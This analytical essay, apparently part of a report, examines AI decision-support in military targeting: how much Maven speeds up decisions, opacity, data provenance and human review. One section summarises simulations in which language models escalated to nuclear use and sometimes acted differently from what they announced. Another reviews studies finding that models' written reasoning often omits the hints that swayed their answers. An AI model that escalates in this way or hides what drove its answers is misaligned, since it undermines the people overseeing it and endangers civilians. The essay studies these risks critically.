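AI can make single steps of a military decision hundreds of times faster, but the whole decision speeds up much less, because people still need time to judge the result and aircraft still need time to fly. The published figures are hard to compare because some measure staff numbers or the time taken by one step, while others measure the number of targets struck in a day, and none measures whether the decisions got better.

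### Scarlet Dragon

Most of the American figures come from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. Soldiers practise the targeting cycle there, starting with simple simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets.

The claim that about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 comes from Probasco. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The claim compares the staff needed for similar performance, so it does not mean that each decision took a hundredth of the time. Probasco gives no figures for how many targets either cell handled or how often it was wrong, and thought details of a system in use should not be published. The 2003 cell also worked during a real invasion, while the 20 soldiers were on exercise.

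In the first round of Scarlet Dragon, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system sent the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes and that soldiers could later do it in under one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The gain is large, but the starting point was a first attempt with new software, which may have been slower than the manual process of the time. Cogbill's description of the pass, reported by MeriTalk (2024), covers taking in data, identifying possible targets and sending them to a shooter, but does not mention legal review or a commander's approval.

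An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had made it five times faster again. CSIS repeats this broader estimate. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now 50 times as fast. It is unclear which steps the official's estimate covers.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to military statements reported by Defense One (2026). CSIS says this is ten times as many as was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure.

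The obvious comparison is 21 March 2003, when the main air campaign against Iraq began. General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected to hit "several hundred targets" over the following hours, according to *Shock and awe begins* (2003). Coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties that day, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and the number of sorties can differ from the number of targets because a bomber can hit several targets and several aircraft can attack the same one. Admiral Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, described its first 24 hours as nearly double the scale of the 2003 opening, the magazine Tell reported. That is far less than a tenfold increase, though Cooper may not have been counting targets.

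Both claims could be roughly right if Maven mainly raised the number of targets each planner can handle. The Americans could already strike hundreds of targets a day in 2003, but with a far larger staff. Striking 1,000 targets also requires a large enough force and enough weapons. Tell reports that the Iran operation involved more than 50,000 troops, over 200 fighter jets and two aircraft carriers.

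The later figures show how unusual the first day was. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and two versions of the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from Central Command (CENTCOM) give running totals from which daily rates can be calculated.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Day 2 | About 250 | About 250 |
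| Days 3 to 13 | About 4,750 | About 430 |
| Days 14 to 38 | About 7,000 | About 280 |

The totals are rounded, so the rates are approximate, especially for the second day. Still, the rate fell by about three quarters overnight, which would not have happened if the speed of the software had set the pace. Staff had prepared the first day's targets long before, which better explains the drop. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. During the war, forces also had to hunt mobile missile launchers, whose positions nobody could have listed in advance. The average over all 38 days, about 340 targets a day, is therefore a better guide to sustained tempo than the first day's rate, though it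 too includes targets from the prepared list.

### The air tasking cycle, stage by stage

The 72-hour cycle for planned air attacks gives a better idea of how much time AI could save over a whole process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the cycle stage by stage and suggest where software would help.

| Hours before the day of attack | Stage | What AI could do | What people would still do |
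|---|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Set priorities | Outside the study | Turn the commander's guidance into priorities |
| 60 to 36 | Choose and rank targets | Keep one current list for every headquarters | Decide which targets matter and may lawfully be attacked |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons | Gather data on weapons, aircraft and crews | Plan each mission |
| 48 to 18 | Allocate aircraft | Produce a schedule in minutes | Review and revise the schedule |
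| 18 to 12 | Write the orders | Generate the documents almost at once | Check and approve them |
| 12 to 0 | Prepare to fly | Outside the study | Brief crews and load aircraft |

Staff now rank targets largely in spreadsheets and slides. Security rules and poor connections often force each headquarters to edit its own copy, and staff then have to spend time reconciling the copies. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from last night's version, aircraft may bomb it anyway. A single shared list would save time and prevent that kind of mistake.

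Software would help less with choosing weapons. A radar and a reinforced bunker need different bombs, and the choice also depends on whether the commander wants a building disabled for a week or destroyed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can make this choice reliably. Planners currently avoid some of the work by having squadrons promise a fixed number of flights a day with a general-purpose load, but a target that needs a specialized weapon still requires calls between the planners and the squadron. AI could at least gather the information for those calls on one screen.

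The largest saving would probably come from allocating aircraft, which now seems to take 12 to 18 hours. An optimiser could produce a schedule in minutes, and review and revision would bring the total to a few hours, according to the study. Computers are also good at the tedious work of writing the orders, which include a call sign, radio frequencies and refuelling times for every aircraft.

The three middle stages take 60 hours in total, but two of them overlap, so they occupy 48 hours of the 72-hour cycle, from hour 60 to hour 12. The other 24 hours go to setting priorities at the start and preparing to fly at the end. If AI made the middle stages ten times as fast, they would take 4.8 hours and the whole cycle would take 28.8, making it 2.5 times as fast as today. Even if the middle stages took no time, the cycle would be only three times as fast.

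An air force can attack at a high rate even with a long planning cycle. Staff issue a new Air Tasking Order every day, so several cycles run at once, and each can include hundreds of targets. But a 72-hour cycle adapts slowly, because staff lock the target list 36 hours before the day of attack. Commanders keep a few aircraft on alert for urgent targets, but not enough to strike several dozen. Adding a mission late means taking aircraft from other missions, which then need replacements.

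A faster cycle could therefore make attacks more accurate in at least one respect. Less time would pass between the last look at a building and the strike on it, so the intelligence would be more recent, and staff could remove a mistaken target later in the process.

### Where the delay goes

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, then

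overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If a decision takes ten hours, eight (80 percent) might go to collecting and formatting data and two to human judgement. Making the data work 50 times as fast, as the anonymous official's two estimates imply, would make the whole decision 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.016), or 4.6, times as fast.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Data work | 8 hours | About 10 minutes |
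| Human judgement | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Share spent on judgement | 20% | 93% |

People work as fast as before, but they now account for nearly all of the remaining time. Faster software would therefore add little. Doubling its speedup to 100-fold would raise the overall gain only from 4.6-fold to 4.8-fold, while halving the time for human judgement would raise it to 8.6-fold. Headquarters that want faster decisions therefore have a reason to cut judgement time, even though that is when people catch mistakes.

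Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks of such systems. They worry that leaders who see software move information quickly will underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still takes. They also write that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless commanders change who decides, who checks and how people oversee the work. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, for example, somebody still had to read the ten options that software drafted in about eight seconds.

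Queues also form when one step speeds up more than the next. If detection software sends 100 candidate targets an hour to reviewers who can handle 40, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After eight hours, 480 candidates are waiting, and a new one at the back of the line will wait 12 hours. By then a mobile launcher has probably left. The headquarters can add reviewers, raise the confidence threshold so that fewer candidates arrive, or let reviewers spend less time on each. The last option is the easiest and the least visible. If reviewers do keep up, the limit becomes the supply of ammunition or the number of aircraft and tankers.

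### Minutes per target

One team that reviews 1,000 targets in 24 hours has 1.44 minutes for each. If twenty teams share the work, they have about 29 minutes for each. The table also includes the average rate in the Iran war and Army leaders' goal, reported by Probasco, for a firing headquarters to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

| Rate | One team | 20 teams |
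|---|---|---|
| 340 targets a day | About 4 minutes | About 84 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day | 1.44 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Twenty-nine minutes may be enough to check recent images of a missile site in open desert, but it is probably too little time to check a city building whose current use is uncertain. Keeping 20 teams working around the clock also requires at least 40 teams in two shifts, far more staff than the 20 people in Scarlet Dragon.

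These figures assume that every candidate is a real target. Reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject, and if they reject half, they have half as long for each candidate. With the launcher detector described earlier, where 15 percent of detections were correct, they would have to review about 6,500 detections to find 1,000 launchers. Twenty teams would then have under four and a half minutes for each detection.

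Preparing targets in advance allows more time for each one. A single team working eight hours a day for 180 days could spend about 86 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. The Americans had planned for months or years, so it would be wrong to conclude that someone approved each of the first day's targets in 1.44 minutes. The number of reviewers and the time they took are not public. But a long planning period does not guarantee careful review of every target, and staff reportedly had to shorten target preparation before the strike on the school at Minab. An early review can also go out of date. A second check just before the attack would correct that, but it would have to fit into the crowded first day.

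### The case for speed

Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting explains why officers value tempo. If one side completes the loop faster, its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Officers call this acting inside the opponent's cycle.

The benefit of faster decisions is easiest to see with a target that moves. For example, a launcher might stay in each place for two hours, and a sensor might find it at a random moment during its stay.

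| Time from detection to impact | Chance that the launcher is still there |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 92% |
| 1 minute | 99% |

Cutting the time from three hours to ten minutes turns certain failure into near-certain success. Going from ten minutes to one raises the chance of success by only about 7 percentage points and leaves almost no time for a second look. Saving those nine minutes matters more if the launcher is about to fire, but hardly matters against a concrete bunker, which will still be there the next day. The right speed therefore depends on the target, and a single goal for all decisions, such as 1,000 an hour, doesn't reflect this.

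Supporters also argue that time saved on data work can go to judgement, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest for ammunition planning. In the ten-hour example, a headquarters could finish in five hours, half the original time, and still have four hours and 50 minutes for judgement instead of two hours.

The software can free up time for review, which is a good argument for buying it, but people may not use the time that way. A commander who fears that the enemy will decide in two hours has little reason to take five. The published tempo figures don't show how much of the saved time went to review.

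### When both sides are fast

Speed helps a force partly because its opponent is slower. If both sides adopt the same tools, much of that advantage disappears, and both have less time to discover mistakes. Denise Garcia (2026), a professor at Northeastern University, warns in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that in a crisis between nuclear powers, AI could speed up events until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what has happened. When one side builds a faster system, its rivals also come under pressure to build one.

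For example, one government's software may mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. That government puts its forces on alert, and the other side's software detects the alert. The second government now has correct evidence of a threatening move but cannot tell that an error caused it. Exposing the error may take another satellite pass or a telephone call between the two capitals.

If people expose half of all such errors within 30 minutes, and half of the rest in each 30 minutes after that, a government that waits an hour before responding will avoid 75 percent of the mistaken responses. A government that waits ten minutes will avoid only 21 percent.

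The argument depends on whether AI speeds up responses more than it speeds up corrections. Software could also expose false alarms sooner, for instance by comparing an alert with a second sensor or a published exercise schedule. In this example, a government that cuts its waiting time from 60 minutes to ten needs corrections to arrive six times as fast to be as safe as before. That is plausible for a faulty sensor reading, but much less so when the correction depends on a frightened government believing its rival. Garcia offers reasoning but no measurements, and there is little to measure because nuclear powers have had few crises, none of them with these tools on both sides.

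### Payne's simulated crises

Researchers have therefore turned to simulations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to full nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline written into the scenario.

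| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out three games in which a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, and opponents learned that they could push it back safely. With one, the median of its highest escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a broad set of nuclear strikes in the last turn before the deadline.

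Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

The deadline results don't prove that time pressure makes AI advisers dangerous, because Payne's deadlines were counted in turns and the models did not have to answer any faster on a given turn. For a losing side, a deadline meant that waiting would bring certain defeat, so the games tested the effect of a last chance more than the effect of a high tempo. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may have caused some of the change. The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have landed in the deadline games about 3 percent of the time.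 Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this calculation can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

The rules favoured escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. A blog post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises another rule. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. These accidents, which never made an action milder, happened 46 times and caused two of the three full nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step in both cases, and only Gemini ever chose full nuclear war deliberately. Payne reports this too, but much of the press coverage left it out.

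The accident rule also limits what the games can show about correcting errors. Only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one, which resembles the false alarm above. But when an accident led to full nuclear war, the game ended at once, so neither side could explain or reverse the accident. A test of Garcia's argument would have to vary the time available for doing so and count how often the two sides used it.

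Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises with wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models provide data about those models and support no conclusions about human wars. The classic texts on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Models trained on those texts may simply reproduce the imbalance. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

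Payne's games had no human players for comparison, but an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This supports Payne's finding about framing, though the earlier study used older models, and newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested.

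Models' sensitivity to framing matters even if no government lets them make decisions. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that human strategists already get advice from models, which shapes their discussions. A staff officer who asks for options "before dawn, when we lose the position" might get more aggressive ones than an officer who describes the same position without a deadline. Headquarters could easily test this by asking both ways and comparing the answers.

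### Faster action and better outcomes

There is strong evidence that AI speeds up parts of targeting, though the exact multiples are doubtful, but much weaker evidence that this speed produces better results. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates from before or after Maven was adopted. According to Tell, Cooper said during the war that Iran's ability to attack was shrinking rapidly. That claim does concern results, but a force of that size would have destroyed many launchers with slower software too.

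To find out what the speed achieved, an armed force would need to compare how many launchers it hit before they fired or moved under the faster process and under a slower one. It would also need to know how many strikes hit the wrong target and how often reviewers changed a recommendation when they had more time.

Tempo also affects how mistakes accumulate. If 1 percent of strikes hit the wrong target, a force that attacks 100 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that attacks 1,000 makes ten. Over a fixed list of 1,000 targets, both forces make ten mistakes, provided that haste does not raise the error rate. But the slower force takes ten days, so if it finds out at the end of the second day what caused the first mistake, it can check the remaining 800 targets for the same fault, whereas the faster force has already attacked them.

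## Why is it hard to tell when an output is wrong?

A force can correct only the mistakes it notices, and a wrong output from a decision-support system often looks like a right one. If the software mislabels a fuel truck as a missile launcher, the truck gets the same map symbol as a real launcher. To tell them apart, users would need to find out how the system produced the output or what data it used. Opacity is the inability to find this out. It comes from the model's internal workings, missing records of where the data came from, secrecy and the division of work among units.

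### Four sources of opacity

A vision model turns an image into a score through millions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything to a person. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) separates two forms of this problem. A system is opaque in practice when somebody could understand it but lacks the training or time, for instance because a retrained version replaces it before a review is complete. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, can understand it. Wood and Rebera think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. In a military example, the Air Force program was 90 percent confident but right about 25 percent of the time. Its scores didn't reveal the failure, which the testers could detect because they already knew the right answers.

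A very simple program can be as opaque as a complex one if nobody recorded where its data came from. If an officer copies one of Transportation Command's estimated supply figures into a briefing without the word "estimate", later readers will take it for a count, even if the arithmetic behind it is easy to follow.

Companies protect their designs as trade secrets, and governments classify how well their systems perform, which keeps some information from people who could use it. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Wood and colleagues had to rely partly on educated guesses to describe some military systems, and they complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that opaque models inside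 a classified bureaucracy are doubly hard to oversee, and that even the officials who make the decisions cannot fully understand them. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since an opponent could use a published list of a detector's weaknesses to hide from it. But secrecy also affects the system's own users. If the software removes material that an ally isn't cleared to see, an allied officer may receive a launcher symbol without the intercepted call it is based on.

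Dividing the work among teams can hide an error even when every record is open. One team labels images, a contractor trains the detector, another team runs the fusion software, an analyst confirms the label and a commander approves the strike. If snow makes the detector less accurate, the people who maintain it may know while the fusion software still uses the old accuracy figures. At Minab, an analyst's note that the site had changed was reportedly stored in a tool separate from the official target database, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) points out that users need transparency about each layer of such a system and about how the layers combine, which it calls highly challenging.

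These problems need different remedies. A perfect explanation of how the model works internally would not supply a missing date, and a complete record does not help an officer who is not allowed to read it.

### What a merged display hides

Aalok Mehta of CSIS describes Maven as "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, intelligence on enemy troops and satellite imagery, Newsmax reports. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants to go further and run a "golden thread" from sensor data through to decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a shared picture to be more complete and to contain fewer copying mistakes, but they also list less cross-checking among the risks. When analysts worked with eight or nine systems, two screens could contradict each other and somebody had to find out why, but fusion software can resolve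 the contradiction before anyone sees it.

Suppose that half of the vehicles at a depot are launchers, and two sensors look at one of the vehicles. Both have the detector's usual 90 percent sensitivity and 5 percent false-alarm rate. One reports a launcher and the other does not. The odds that the vehicle is a launcher become 1 × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.10 / 0.95), or about 1.9 to 1, and the display shows 65 percent. A single blurred picture from a poor sensor, which flags 65 percent of launchers and 35 percent of other vehicles, would also produce 65 percent. An analyst should respond differently to the two cases, because when two good sensors disagree, one is wrong and somebody should find out which, whereas the blurred picture calls for a better picture.

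A display can hide the age of a detection in the same way. If two independent detections give a 77 percent probability that a vehicle is a launcher, that figure describes the moment when the sensors recorded the vehicle. With the two-hour stays assumed earlier, a launcher has a 25 percent chance of still being there 90 minutes after a sensor finds it. The chance of finding a launcher at that spot is then 0.77 × 0.25, or 19 percent. A symbol that still shows 77 percent would badly mislead anyone planning a strike.

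A merged display also omits whatever the software ranked too low. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. They argue that such systems shape the decision before a person is involved. A reviewer can examine every listed target and still have no way to notice that a more important one is missing.

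### One symbol, traced back

In a hypothetical example, an officer looks at a map at 06:00 and sees a symbol labelled "missile launcher, 98 percent, updated 05:30". The software treats every report as independent and attaches only detections to a symbol, so it ignores searches that found nothing. The vehicle is in the large area where 1 percent of vehicles are launchers.

| Time | Record | Probability on the display | Correct probability |
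|---|---|---|---|
| 03:10 | A vision model detects a launcher in drone video | 15% | 15% |
| 03:20 | A radar image covers the same spot, and the detector finds no launcher | 15% | 2% |
| 04:00 | A unit's situation report repeats the drone detection | 77% | 2% |
| 05:30 | An intelligence summary repeats the situation report | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column is based on three assumptions: the radar detector is as good as the drone's, their errors are independent, and the vehicle did not move between 03:10 and 03:20. Only one detection supports the symbol, and a second sensor failed to confirm it. The label is also misleading because it shows when the summary arrived, 05:30, instead of when the drone recorded its video, 03:10. Even a real launcher would have left by 06:00 if it never stays in one place for more than two hours.

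To discover this, the officer would need to see:

- the original image or signal as well as the label
- the time when the sensor recorded it, separate from the time of the last update
- which reports are independent and which repeat another
- any search that found nothing and any report that contradicts the label
- the version of the model and the conditions in which its developers tested it
- who confirmed or changed the label, and what that person looked at.

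Nobody could read all the details for hundreds of symbols, but a display could show the most important ones by default and the rest on request. "One source, 2 hours 50 minutes old, one contrary search" takes up little more room than "98 percent" and would be much more useful. The information would still help only if people acted on it. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly set aside warnings that target records were out of date.

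Software can produce such a trace only if it has kept records of where the data came from and how it was later changed. The officer at the map needs both, but specialists use slightly different terms for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "lineage" for the processing steps a piece of data goes through and "provenance" for a wider record that also covers who created the data, under what authority and whether others can trust it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" only for the origin and "lineage" for later changes.

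Medical researchers have shown that detailed records are feasible. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews systems that store datasets, processing steps, models and human approvals as linked entries. An auditor can query these records to trace a dataset's origin or check whether a person approved a step. The systems mostly document how developers built a model. A military system would also have the harder task of tracking live reports through every paraphrase and summary.

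US defence purchasing rules do not yet clearly require a programme to record which data trained its model. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary "Targeting AI" programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software. The programme fuses data from several sensors and recommends targets. Of the five areas they examined, only testing had explicit guidance. The rules are strong on protecting data from theft, but they set no minimum content for provenance or label quality. They also leave it unclear how to link a dataset to the model trained on it, and that model to the software in the field. If a detector started to fail, a programme office that had met every requirement might not be able to tell which images had trained the version in use. One analyst made all the judgements. The study also covers the written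 rules, not practice, so Maven, which tags its data, may keep better records than the rules require.

### Confidence scores and highlighted regions

A confidence score shows how strongly a model favours a label. Even when a model is well calibrated, its scores match its accuracy only across many detections and in conditions like those it was tested in. Someone looking at a single score may have no way to know whether today's conditions are similar.

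The score also covers less than the commander needs to know. A detector estimates whether part of an image shows a launcher, not whether the launcher is still there or whether an attack would be lawful. A detector's 0.9, a fused probability of 77 percent and a language model's "high confidence" can also look alike on the screen, but they come from different calculations, and nobody should rank targets by comparing them directly. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' imagined list, the sources are probably more useful to a reviewer than the confidence levels, because the reviewer can open a source and check it.

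Some image-recognition tools highlight the regions that affected the score most. A simple method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Suppose a detector gives a vehicle a score of 0.90. Covering the vehicle lowers the score to 0.70, while covering only the tracks in the mud beside it lowers the score to 0.30. The analyst learns that the model relied mainly on the ground, as the networks in Shaya's radar experiments did, and has good reason to distrust the label.

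A highlight in the right place is weaker evidence, because it shows where the model found its pattern but not what the pattern was. The launch tube would light up whether the model responded to its shape, its paint or its shadow, and a good decoy would light up in the right place too. The method can also miss features the model relies on. If either the tube or the wheels are enough to keep the score high, covering them one at a time doesn't lower it, and neither is highlighted. Highlights also can't show a wall built after the satellite took the picture.

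### Do a language model's reasons match what drove its answer?

Language models can explain themselves in fluent sentences, which are more persuasive than a coloured patch. Many newer models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint was almost certainly the cause, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7 percent of cases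 for the worst model and 89.9 percent for the best. Earlier tests had found acknowledgement rates of 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

The hints that matter most for a military staff are those that suggested a user's or expert's preferred answer, and the models acknowledged these only 53.9 percent of the time. An officer who writes "the colonel thinks this is a launcher" may get an assessment that agrees with the colonel but cites only the vehicle's length and its position near a road. The colonel could then mistake the assessment for independent support.

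Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A headquarters that keeps only the final answer would discard much of the evidence of what went wrong. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because Young had shown earlier that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results almost 13 percentage points apart. The questions came from academic tests, and newer models may perform differently.

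Even reasoning that leaves nothing out can mislead a reader about which step mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The two sentences looked equally important, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models, asked to pick out the steps that mattered, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

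Du and colleagues also found that a model could do much of the work on a problem before it began writing out its reasoning. When a small model wrote long reasoning, 61 percent of its responses were already more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onward. They studied small models and mostly mathematics, so the figure may not apply to military planning.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, reports that a model's written reasoning has more influence on its answer when the problem needs more computation and when the model has been trained to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies this influence by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they carry through to the answer. The reasoning behind a complicated flight schedule may therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind a quick judgement that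 a vehicle is a launcher. The review also cites the conclusion that reading a model's reasoning can expose bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

A system's written reasoning is still worth keeping, because a reader who finds an invented road or an outdated stock figure in it has found a real problem, even if the reasoning leaves other things out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require faithful, readable reasoning from the systems it buys and to make suppliers state the limits on how well those systems can be interpreted.

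A staff can also test a stated reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a method in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model's stated reason for recommending the longer route to the launcher is air defences on the direct one, the staff can delete the air defences from the input and ask again. If the model still recommends the longer route, the air defences were not decisive, or at least not the only sufficient reason. Answers vary by chance, so the staff should run both versions several times.

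An explanation can also be wrong even when it accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation. A model may recommend a delivery on day 2.5 because the battery was reported to have 600 rounds, but if that report is 36 hours old, the battery will run out before the delivery arrives.

### Should commanders use what they cannot explain?

The argument for requiring explanations rests on the commander's responsibility. A commander who approves an attack must judge whether it is lawful and wise, and be able to justify that judgement afterwards. If a system makes a recommendation without giving reasons, the commander can accept or reject it but cannot weigh its merits. The commander also cannot foresee which unusual case will make the system fail, so it is hard to know where to forbid its use. On this view, a good average record does not solve the problem, because the software's success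 with other buildings does not protect the people in one it gets wrong.

Those who would trust a system on its test record reply that armed forces have always relied on things they cannot explain. Few pilots could derive the behaviour of a jet engine, and an experienced sergeant may sense an ambush without being able to say how. People trust the engine and the sergeant because of their records. An explanation can mislead, since a fluent account of a wrong answer may convince more people than a score alone would. Test results are more informative than a plausible explanation. A detector that makes no mistakes in 300 independent test cases probably has a true error rate below 1 percent in those conditions.

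Wood and Rebera defend a more cautious version of this reply. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from small cues what the animal is about to do and when it has reached its limits. Explanation tools can help an operator get to know a system in this way, but cannot replace experience with it. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the operator looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The operator can catch that mistake without knowing how the model works, because the video is enough to check the output.

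Their default, however, is not to use an opaque system. They think a commander should consider one when it would clearly improve matters, and above all when the commander's own capacity for judgement would otherwise run out. In their view, fatigue and overload deplete that limited capacity, and rest restores it. In their example, a commander can handle the present threat but expects to lose control if the enemy opens another front. If simpler software and other people cannot take on enough of the work, the commander may responsibly hand some of the image analysis to an opaque system. They say the commander should not use the system without at least a minimum understanding of what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be, because otherwise nobody can set sensible limits on where and when to use it.

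The proposal is sensible about overload, but it asks people to assess their own judgement when they are most tired. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should withdraw the choice from anyone unfit to make it, though those superiors may be overloaded too. They also suggest that a commander who has delegated tasks should finish the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This is a serious risk, since it leaves almost no reserve for an emergency that night. The paper is a philosophical argument and does not measure whether commanders can estimate their own limits.

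The comparison with animals and engines also weakens when conditions change. A handler works with the same dog for years and quickly sees whether it was right, but a software update can replace a detector overnight, and the operator's experience is then with the old version. Operators may not learn what was in a building until weeks after a strike, if they ever do. They also can't use three hundred successes in summer deserts to put an upper limit on the error rate in snow, and an opponent who learns how the detector works has a strong reason to create conditions that the tests did not include.

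How much weight test results can bear therefore depends on the use:

| Use | Can tested reliability justify it? | What else users need |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a gearbox may fail | Usually, because mechanics can inspect the part and a false alarm does limited harm | Records of how often warnings were right |
| Sorting drone video for analysts | Yes, in terrain and weather like those of the tests | Occasional checks of video in which the software found nothing |
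| Planning deliveries | Partly, because staff can check the plan against known limits | Recent counts of stock and trucks |
| Attacking a building in a city | No, because each case differs and nobody can undo a mistake | Recent evidence about that building from sources other than the model |

A dated photograph and a second, independent source would help more in assessing the building than an explanation of the model's internal workings. Commanders can reasonably find such a target with software they cannot explain if they can use other evidence to explain why they are attacking it.

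## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Every use of an AI decision-support system is supposed to include a person who can reject its recommendations. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that this creates a false sense of security, because adding a person does not by itself make the system safer to use. That person may rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants (*automation bias*) or reject advice they ought to follow (*algorithm aversion*).

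Both are harmful in the launcher example, where the software flags 585 vehicles and only 90 are launchers. The table gives invented results for four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Launchers approved (of 90) | Other vehicles approved (of 495) | Share of approvals that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Trusts the software too much | 89 | 248 | 26% |
| Checks carefully | 81 | 25 | 76% |
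| Distrusts the software | 45 | 5 | 90% |

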